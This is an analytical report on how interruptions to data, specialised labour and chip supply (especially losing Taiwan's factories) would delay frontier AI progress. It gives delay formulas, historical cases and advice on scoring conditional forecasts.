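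Copyright cases have so far changed the price of books more than their availability. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, around $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement was very large for a copyright case, but equal to only about two weeks of the company's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The case shows that a developer with enough money can replace pirate libraries with printed books, but not whether it could manage without books, because Anthropic kept its models and could still buy more books.

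The third shock was to a supplier, Scale AI, which had worked for all the leading developers and earned more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. Customers didn't want a rival's partner to see what they were training on, and Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale.

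Other vendors grew quickly. By summer 2026, annualised revenue had reached $2 billion at Mercor and passed $1 billion at Handshake. Micro1's rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, according to Inc. Russia. Much of this growth would have happened anyway, because developers were buying more data of this kind. Still, it shows that no single vendor was necessary for more than a few months, since the experts could sign up with another one. This was also a fairly weak test, because customers chose when to leave and Kantrowitz still listed Google DeepMind among Scale's clients in February 2026.

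Mercor also had a crisis in March 2026, when attackers broke in through its software supply chain. Huxiu puts the leak at four terabytes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, yet Mercor's revenue for the half-year was 70% higher than a year earlier. Developers can evidently switch vendors, but they kept buying expert-written tasks throughout both episodes, so neither tested what would happen without those tasks.

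Losing the supply of new tasks would probably affect developers sooner than losing new web text. Old text remains useful for training, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's stock of text grows by at most 10% a year, so a year without new pages would leave a developer with over 90% of what it would otherwise have had. The missing text would matter mainly for knowledge of recent events. Tasks become less useful as a model improves, because it learns little from those it can already solve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A developer that received no new tasks for six months would have to write its own, generate them with AI or train on tasks that were becoming too easy.

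## Testing whether specialised labour is necessary

Specialists who write training tasks can move between vendors in weeks, but other specialists take years to replace because their replacements need training first. Three groups matter most to frontier AI, and each works at a different point in the supply chain.

| Group | What suffers first without them | Time to train a replacement | Rough numbers |
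|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier researchers | New methods and training runs | Often a doctorate, then a few years in a laboratory | A leading developer's whole staff can be in the low thousands |
| Chip-process and lithography engineers | Yields, then chip output | A degree, then several years on one process | TSMC employs over 80,000 people in all |
| Data-centre electricians and builders | New capacity, while existing sites keep running | Four to five years for an electrician | About 800,000 electricians in the United States |

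Anyone who claims that specialised labour is necessary also has to specify whether they mean a person, a team or a whole occupation. Electricians train to a common standard, so one can take over another's work, and only the occupation as a whole could be necessary. A chip engineer may know one step of one process extremely well and depend on hundreds of colleagues for the rest, so the necessary unit is more likely to be the team. The unit is less obvious for researchers, and companies pay some of them as if a single person could be necessary.

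### Departures as tests

Sudden departures can test whether specialised labour is necessary, provided that people didn't leave because of how the work was going. Researchers often quit projects that they expect to fail, and the failure then looks like a result of their leaving.

Studying deaths avoids this problem. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), studied eminent life scientists who died while still active, and found that their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed lower. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), did the same for ordinary American inventors. Eight years after an inventor's early death, the co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower than they would otherwise have been. Losing a collaborator, even one who wasn't famous, evidently causes a lasting drop in output, but the survivors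 still produced most of what they otherwise would have.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

The best comparison of skills with equipment comes from Germany. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used two shocks unrelated to the quality of a university's science. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Göttingen lost more than half its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments from 1926 to 1980 and compared how output changed at those that lost more scientists or buildings and those that lost fewer.

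| Loss of 10% | Effect on output at first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | −0.2 standard deviations | Persisted |
| Buildings | −0.05 standard deviations | Disappeared |

If departments' output followed a bell curve, an average department that lost a tenth of its scientists would fall from the 50th percentile of output to the 42nd, while one that lost a tenth of its buildings would fall only to the 48th.

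The damage lasted partly because good scientists attract others. Waldinger found that dismissing the stars did the most harm, because they had drawn other successful scientists to the department. Germany had therefore failed to replace something like a team with a reputation, which a university can't restore by filling the same number of posts.

The result is limited evidence about AI because mathematicians in the 1930s needed very little equipment, and a university could rebuild a lecture hall with ordinary materials and labour. An AI developer couldn't replace lost accelerators that way if TSMC had stopped making them. The study supports the claim that a strong research group is hard to replace, but it can't show that skills matter more than compute.

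The United States gained some of the expertise that Germany lost. Moser, Voena and Waldinger estimated that American patents rose by 31% in the chemical fields of the scientists who had fled there. A study of German departments alone would miss this gain. Similarly, an AI researcher who joins a rival laboratory is lost to one company but still works at the frontier.

### Researchers who change laboratories

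OpenAI has lost important people several times. A small group left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI later released ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired at least eight OpenAI researchers, reportedly offering some people more than $100 million. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and stayed at the frontier. Meta had money, chips and some of OpenAI's former researchers, yet in late 2026 Google was still comparing itself with OpenAI and Anthropic.

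Anthropic's history shows that a team can take its skills to a new company. With enough money from investors, its founders had a frontier model about three years after leaving OpenAI. The closest thing to a test of a laboratory losing its whole staff came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within five days, so nobody learned how long Microsoft would have needed to build a working laboratory with those employees but without OpenAI's code and models.

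Google is the most recent case. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that several prominent people had left and that Google was releasing more slowly than its competitors. SemiAnalysis stopped counting Google DeepMind as a frontier laboratory in August, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. That month Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder, as its head. By the end of November, four Gemini 4 models had put Google back among the leaders, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

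The timing weakens this evidence that Google could do without the people it lost. Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that the gains came largely from bets made six or seven months earlier. People who had left by July may have helped to make those bets, in which case the damage from their leaving would appear only in later models. The earlier slowdown is just as hard to interpret. Alberto suspects that Hassabis chose to focus on models that simulate the physical world instead of agents that automate AI research. If so, the change of strategy could have caused both the slow releases and some of the departures.

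None of these cases removed many researchers from the frontier as a whole, so a forecaster has to calculate the effect of such a loss. Suppose all frontier developers lost half their researchers for a year, kept enough staff to run their training jobs, and found better methods at half the usual rate. If algorithmic efficiency normally grows 2.7-fold a year and physical compute fivefold, the delay formula gives a little over two months. With the higher estimate of tenfold efficiency growth, it gives three and a half months. Such a loss is therefore close to the three-month threshold for necessity, and whether it exceeds the threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which nobody has measured well.

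### Visa restrictions

Governments could cause such a loss by restricting immigration, but so far they have mostly made hiring more expensive. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers abroad. The charge could stop a university from hiring someone, but it is small for a company that offers researchers millions of dollars a year.

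Companies can also employ people abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon estimated that American multinationals hired 0.4 extra workers abroad for each visa they were refused, and the most international of them hired 0.9. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research staff in London, so a visa refusal is more likely to change where a researcher works than to end the work.

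Specialists who have to be on site are harder to move around. On 4 September 2025, American immigration officers arrested 475 people at a battery factory that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of them there to install machinery. Hyundai's chief executive expected the factory to be delayed by at least two to three months. Chip factories also need experienced crews from the countries where the machines or processes come from.

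### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory, in Phoenix, in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers who knew how to install equipment in an advanced chip factory. It said it would send technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Local unions objected to its request for about 500 visas, and the two sides reached an agreement that December.

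TSMC had also sent several hundred newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for a year or more of training. By the summer of 2024, about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. The factory began mass production of 4-nanometre chips at the end of 2024, and an executive said in a webinar that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. He had an incentive to report good yields, but Apple and Nvidia have since had chips made there, which they would be unlikely to do if yields were poor.

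Process know-how can move between continents in under four years, and moving it took only about 1% of TSMC's employees. Skills don't account for all of that time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has complained that construction in Arizona takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because of permits. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, went from groundbreaking to mass production in about 32 months, roughly a year less than the Phoenix factory, though Kumamoto makes older and simpler chips.

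TSMC's engineers in Arizona were reproducing a process that Taiwanese factories had already run for years, and they could call on colleagues in Taiwan when something went wrong. That is easier than recovering from the loss of those colleagues. If TSMC's teams in Taiwan became unavailable, a few thousand people in Arizona could probably keep existing lines running for a while, but they would have much more trouble developing the next process.

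A single engineer can still help a chipmaker that is behind. Liang Mong-song, a former senior director of research and development at TSMC, helped Samsung catch up in the early 2010s and joined SMIC in 2017. Two years later SMIC was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips. But he had help from many other Taiwanese engineers SMIC recruited, and the company's yields on more advanced chips are still poor.

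In October 2022, the United States barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within days, American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the memory maker YMTC. YMTC kept producing and later brought out more advanced memory. But the United States restricted its access to new American machines and parts at the same time, so its case can't show how much losing the engineers mattered.

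### Electricians and builders

Employers' organisations report a serious shortage of construction workers. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 45% of firms said that shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. Associated Builders and Contractors estimated in January 2026 that the industry would need to attract 349,000 additional workers that year. It calculates this figure from forecasts of construction spending, not from a count of vacancies, so the estimated shortage shrinks if builders cancel projects.

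While asking for federal help in October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that its plans for the next five years would require about 20% of the country's existing tradespeople, such as specialised electricians and mechanics. A rough calculation for electricians gives a much smaller share. If each gigawatt of data centres occupied 2,000 electricians for a year, a round number chosen for illustration, the 12 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026 would need 24,000, or 3% of American electricians.

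Data centres can attract enough skilled workers by paying more than house builders do. This moves most of the shortage to other construction, as Olson's account of wartime shortages would predict. Contractors can also assemble electrical rooms in a factory and deliver them finished. Hiring is hardest in remote places where several large sites compete for the same crews, and the problem could become national if AI construction keeps growing faster than apprentices can qualify.

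A moderate shortage of builders would cause only a small delay. If it cut developers' new computing capacity by a fifth for a year, they would end the year with 16% less compute than expected and be about three and a half weeks behind. If nobody could finish any new data centres for a year, the delay would be seven to eight months, the same as for a year without new chips. Builders as a group are therefore necessary if the loss of their labour is nearly total and lasts a year. No single contractor is necessary, and a shortage like the present one falls well short of the threshold.

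### How far AI replaces researchers

Google DeepMind has published one of the few direct measurements of how much work its staff fully delegate to AI. AI writes more than 75% of its production code, but in September 2026 its staff fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an AI agent, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. A human still had to steer or contribute directly to the other 88% or so, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*.

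If the delegated changes are of average size, full delegation could let the same staff produce at most 1/(1 − 0.119) = 1.14 times as much code. The delegated share is rising quickly, from 7.5% in April to 11.9%. It will reach half by about the start of 2028 if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month, or by spring 2030 if it rises by the same number of percentage points each month. Two measurements are too few to tell which is more likely.

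Writing code is also only part of research. People at Google DeepMind still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training has gone wrong. Argon, the strongest Gemini 4 model at the time, solved only about half the tasks in an internal test of research work.

AI has probably done more at Anthropic, where METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, this means progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

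Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right about the tasks people had in mind, the company as a whole could have sped up far less. A 12-fold gain on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would only double overall productivity.

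These gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, which doesn't make the researchers unnecessary. If AI doubles each researcher's output but every task still needs a person to steer it, a laboratory that loses half its researchers will produce only as much as it did before it had AI. To make up for the missing researchers, AI has to do whole tasks alone or let each remaining person supervise more agents than before.

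AI is getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests of these decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

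People in the industry disagree about how long human researchers will remain necessary. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months, perhaps sooner. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Big Technology that the industry was "pretty far from the end state". In late 2026, human researchers as a group were still necessary, at least by the test of losing most of them for a year, but this finding could become outdated sooner than any other about labour.

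### What high pay measures

High pay for researchers is poor evidence that any of them is necessary. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If a researcher could make that compute 0.25% more useful than the next-best candidate could, they would be worth $100 million a year to the company, but losing them would make the compute only 0.25% less useful. High pay can therefore reflect the size of the budget a researcher influences. It can also reflect the benefit of weakening a competitor by hiring its researchers, which has no value to the frontier as a whole.

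The total wage bill, like the sales shares in Hulten's theorem, can be used to predict only the effects of small changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Losing 1% of the researchers would then reduce output by about a third of 1%, but the estimate doesn't show how much output would fall if half of them left.

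Low pay is also a poor guide to whether labour is necessary. The median American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, and nobody could connect a new data centre to its power supply without electricians.

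## Forecasting the effect of a future interruption

Past interruptions show how companies coped with losses of known size. To forecast the effect of a new one, an analyst has to estimate how much compute it would remove, how much that would slow progress, and how far developers could compensate.

### From missing chips to missing compute

The world's installed AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If the stock starts a year at 1, it normally ends at 2.6, and 1.6 of that is new. If half the new chips never arrive, it ends at 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. On its normal path the stock would have passed 1.8 after 7.4 months, so the world is 4.6 months behind. For a loss of a share c of new chips lasting T years, when the stock normally grows by a factor G a year,

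delay in years = T − ln[1 + (1 − c)(G^T − 1)] / ln(G)

| New chips lost | Delay after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | If the loss never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 months | 1.6 months | 2.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 months | 4.6 months | 7.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 90% | 5.3 months | 10.1 months | 18.3 months | 29 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | No limit |

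In the last column, permanently losing half of all new chips causes a delay of less than nine months, because the remaining supply keeps growing as fast as before. Slower growth does more harm in the long run, because the delay gets longer every year.

The table assumes that the chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year, that chips never wear out and that lost production is not made up later. The growth rate has little effect on the delay. Halving new chips for a year causes a delay of 5.0 months if the stock normally doubles each year, and 4.3 months if it grows 3.3-fold, the average since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Wear also has little effect. If a tenth of the chips fail or retire each year, the delay from halving rises from 4.6 to 5.0 months, and the delay from a full stop rises from 12 to 13.3 months.

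Whether the factories catch up matters much more. Suppose deliveries stop for a year and the factories then resume at the output they would have reached without the interruption. A year later, the delay has shrunk from 12 months to 3.4, because the missing chips are few compared with the new ones. If the factories instead resume at their old output and grow from there, the delay stays at 12 months. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the interruption only stops deliveries or also stops the factories from expanding.

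### From missing compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and F is an unknown function. The exponent β measures how much harder algorithmic improvements become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Over time, the exponential growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Since time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially, F must be a power law, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

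A test of the power law used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. Ten times as much training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the points lay close to a straight line over four orders of magnitude, though the largest models fell somewhat below that line.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards a harder milestone falls in the slow period. If the trend continued unbroken, the stricter standard would move the date by only a few months to a year, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*.

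The forecast dates are sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, as the data suggest, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. In their trend, the time horizon doubles every seven months, whereas METR now estimates 131 days. The model's biggest gap is that it treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so AI systems that do research can't speed up progress. Adding human researchers as an input made little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by 45%, compared with 50% without them. But METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI labour already matters, and the model can't represent a period in which software improves itself without more chips.

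The proportional rule may remain valid after the dates become outdated. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to run out of other companies' chips to take over within a few years, after which their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. If their growth fell from fourfold to 2.6-fold a year, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 190 under the rule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted an earlier slowdown. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035. There was no sign of a slowdown in November 2026, when Epoch AI found compute spending still growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

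Other evidence suggests that algorithms depend less on compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 improvements in how developers train models. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. However, this counts every improvement equally, and the largest improvements of the past decade helped mainly at large scale. METR's researchers took a middle view in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They expected limits on compute to slow growth somewhat and extra work on algorithms to make up part of the loss.

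For a year with no new chips at all, the choice among these views gives the following delays, if algorithms normally improve 2.7-fold a year:

| Algorithms during the year | Improvement | Delay in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Improve as usual | 2.7-fold | 5.9 months |
| Slow gradually | 2.0-fold | 7.7 months |
| Slow at once, in proportion to compute | None | 12 months |

The middle row comes from putting a constant E into the second equation, with the rate of discovery proportional to experimental compute (λ = 1). Researchers keep experimenting on the chips they have, so they keep finding improvements, but more slowly than if the number of chips were growing. That is the most realistic of the three for an interruption of a year or two, because the proportional rule describes what happens after algorithms have had time to adjust. (Earlier estimates of seven to eight months for a year without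 chips assumed that algorithms improved as usual but used the fivefold growth of the largest training runs. Here frontier developers keep a fixed share of the world's compute.)

### What developers could do about it

Chips on their way to data centres would postpone the effect of an interruption but not reduce it, because their buyers would have installed them anyway. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, leaving about 4 million still to be installed. Only extra stocks would reduce the effect. If designers held three months' worth of finished accelerators in reserve, the compute delay from losing 90% of new chips for two years would fall from 18.3 months to 16.5.

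Moving chips from serving users to research would help more. OpenAI splits its compute about evenly between the two, so moving half of the chips that serve users would raise research compute by 50%. The company would lose revenue, though, when it needed money to outbid others for scarce chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output is already growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models if the trend continues. An interruption would make them do so sooner.

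Frontier developers could also take chips from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, but they were already planning to increase their share. A forecaster should count only the chips they would take beyond those plans, because the forecast without an interruption already includes the planned increase.

Running old hardware for longer adds very little. When the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up at most 6% of it.

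### Losing Taiwan's leading-edge factories

Taiwan is the obvious case because TSMC's factories there make nearly all leading-edge processors and do most of the advanced packaging. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* covers conflicts between 2026 and 2030 that range from a quarantine of the main ports lasting several weeks to a major war. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios and estimated that a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. Forecasting the effect on AI also requires estimating how long developers would go without chips.

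Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip production vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that gives other firms 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another discussion in which world processor output falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory would take about two years and building a new one four to five. Delivery of ASML's machines alone takes 12 to 18 months. The Stimson Center thinks the United States would need decades to match Taiwan's cluster of suppliers and skilled workers, but replacing much of Taiwan's output wouldn't require matching its costs.

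Some production would continue outside Taiwan. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success* reports that TSMC's factories abroad now run in high volume. The Arizona site should be making 2-nanometre chips by 2030, according to Taiwan News. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2025) cites a TrendForce forecast that the United States will make about 22% of the world's advanced logic chips by 2030, up from 11% in 2021. But wafers made in Arizona must be packaged before they can be used, and most of the packaging plants are in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also have factories, but chip designers would have to redo their designs to use them.

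Suppose that 10% of the normal supply of new accelerators survives, that algorithmic progress slows gradually, and that developers move half of the chips serving users to research. The columns below represent a blockade that leaves the factories intact, a war after which rivals re-equip existing factories, and a war after which somebody has to build new ones.

| Delay when the loss ends | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 4½ years |
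|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| Capability, before developers move any chips | 3 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| Capability, after they move them | None | 9 months | 20 months |

The delay grows more slowly than the loss because, in the formula, the surviving 10% expands along with the world's normal output. If those factories stayed at their initial rate, the compute delay after four and a half years would be about four years instead of 27 months. The longest case is the least reliable because it assumes that compute would normally have grown 74-fold, which investors might never have paid for.

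Changing one assumption at a time in the two-year case, where the delay is nine months, shows which of them matter.

| Assumption | Favourable value | Delay | Unfavourable value | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6 months | None | 4½ years | 20 months |
| Surviving supply | 22% | 6 months | None | 13 months |
| Users' chips moved to research | All | 6 months | None | 14 months |
| Algorithms | Improve as usual | 6 months | Slow at once | 13 months |
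| Normal growth of compute | 2-fold a year | 7 months | 3.3-fold a year | 10 months |

The forecast depends most on how long the interruption lasts, which depends mainly on whether the factories survive. A good study of how quickly Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants outside Taiwan could expand chip production and packaging would therefore improve the forecast more than a better estimate of how fast compute normally grows.

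### Conditional forecasts and how to score them

The nine-month delay is a forecast of what would follow if Taiwan's production stopped for two years, not of how likely that is. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that the prediction market Manifold had put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%, and complains that AI forecasts usually leave out war without saying so. Multiplying 37% by nine months gives an average delay of a little over three months, but that average doesn't match the delay expected either with a war or without one. If the forecaster publishes the probability and the delay separately, a reader who disagrees about the chance of war can still use the delay.

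The condition in a forecast needs careful wording. A forecast of what happens "if China invades Taiwan" has to account for frightened investors and governments that want chips for their armies, as well as the loss of the factories. In March 2022, Moll and colleagues forecast what would happen if Russian gas stopped, whichever side stopped it, so their forecast still applied when Russia made the decision instead of Germany.

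When data are scarce, forecasters ask experts. The organiser privately asks each expert the same fully specified question, requesting a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 80% of the time. The experts then read one another's reasons, with names removed, and revise their answers. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, they also answer test questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and the experts whose ranges best fit those answers get more weight. For an interruption in Taiwan, the panel should include factory and packaging engineers to estimate how long it would last and AI researchers to estimate its effect on progress, since few people know both subjects.

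The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people had estimated in April 2026 the chance that TSMC's third-quarter revenue would be lower than a year earlier if the helium shortage continued, and one had said 5% and the other 40%. Revenue rose 41% in dollars, so the first would score 0.0025 and the second 0.16.

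A forecaster can score an 80% range by adding its width to ten times the distance by which it misses. Lower scores are better. If the true delay turned out to be 14 months, a range of 4 to 12 months would score 8 + 20 = 28, and a range of 2 to 20 months would score 18. If the delay were ten months, the narrower range would score better, at 8 against 18.

A conditional forecast can only be scored if its condition comes true, and with luck, most of the worrying conditions never will. Forecasters can practise on smaller interruptions. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) forecast in April that even many more months without shipping through Hormuz would be unlikely to stop Asian chip factories, and the leading chipmakers' results since then support this. But the forecast rated the risk as "low", which could mean 2% or 20%, so nobody can calculate a score for it.

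Software can practice on far more cases than people can. In *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, Hur and Samtani (2026) trained a model on a network of 15,186 companies and tested it on six later quarters held out from training. For 116 chip companies, its average error in forecasting the next quarter's change in revenue was 23.6% lower than that of the best rival method. The test quarters, from mid-2023 to the end of 2024, included nothing close to the loss of Taiwan's supply, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would forecast the effects of such a loss.

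Delay is also hard to measure because nobody observes the world without the interruption. The experts should therefore also forecast quantities that somebody will count, such as the number of accelerators shipped in the following year or the size of the largest training run. Otherwise the two sides can keep arguing about the baseline, as German economists still do about gas.

### Common errors

Forecasters can overestimate the effect of an interruption if they treat every input as irreplaceable. Someone who assumed in March 2026 that chipmaking uses inputs in fixed proportions would have predicted that losing 30% of the world's helium supply would cut chip production by 30%. Before making that assumption, a forecaster should ask which other users of the input would give it up before chipmakers did.

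**Assuming that prices solve everything.** High prices brought Germany gas that other countries had already produced, but no price would get a leading-edge factory built within six months. This limits what Germany's success can teach about Taiwan, though Moll and colleagues count Taiwan among the cases for which it holds lessons. The opposite mistake is to worry about an input's price when the danger is losing the input altogether. Akimitsu draws this distinction for inputs that make up a small share of costs. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, according to Epoch AI. The company could pay several times as much and still make a profit, but it couldn't run its factories through a long blackout.

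A forecast can overstate a delay by counting the same shortage more than once. If TSMC makes half as many processors, designers ship half as many accelerators and data centres install half as many, because the same chips are missing at each stage. A forecaster who multiplies the three halves together would put supply at an eighth of normal and the compute delay after a year at almost ten months, instead of 4.6 months.

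**Ignoring simultaneous losses.** A war over Taiwan could also interrupt shipping from South Korea, where SK Hynix makes memory and Samsung has the factories that might replace some of TSMC's output. China could stop exporting gallium and rare earths at the same time. Each loss might be manageable on its own. In the two-year case, losing the surviving 10% as well raises the delay from 9 months to 13. It would probably also lengthen the interruption, because the companies meant to replace Taiwan's output would be short of supplies themselves.
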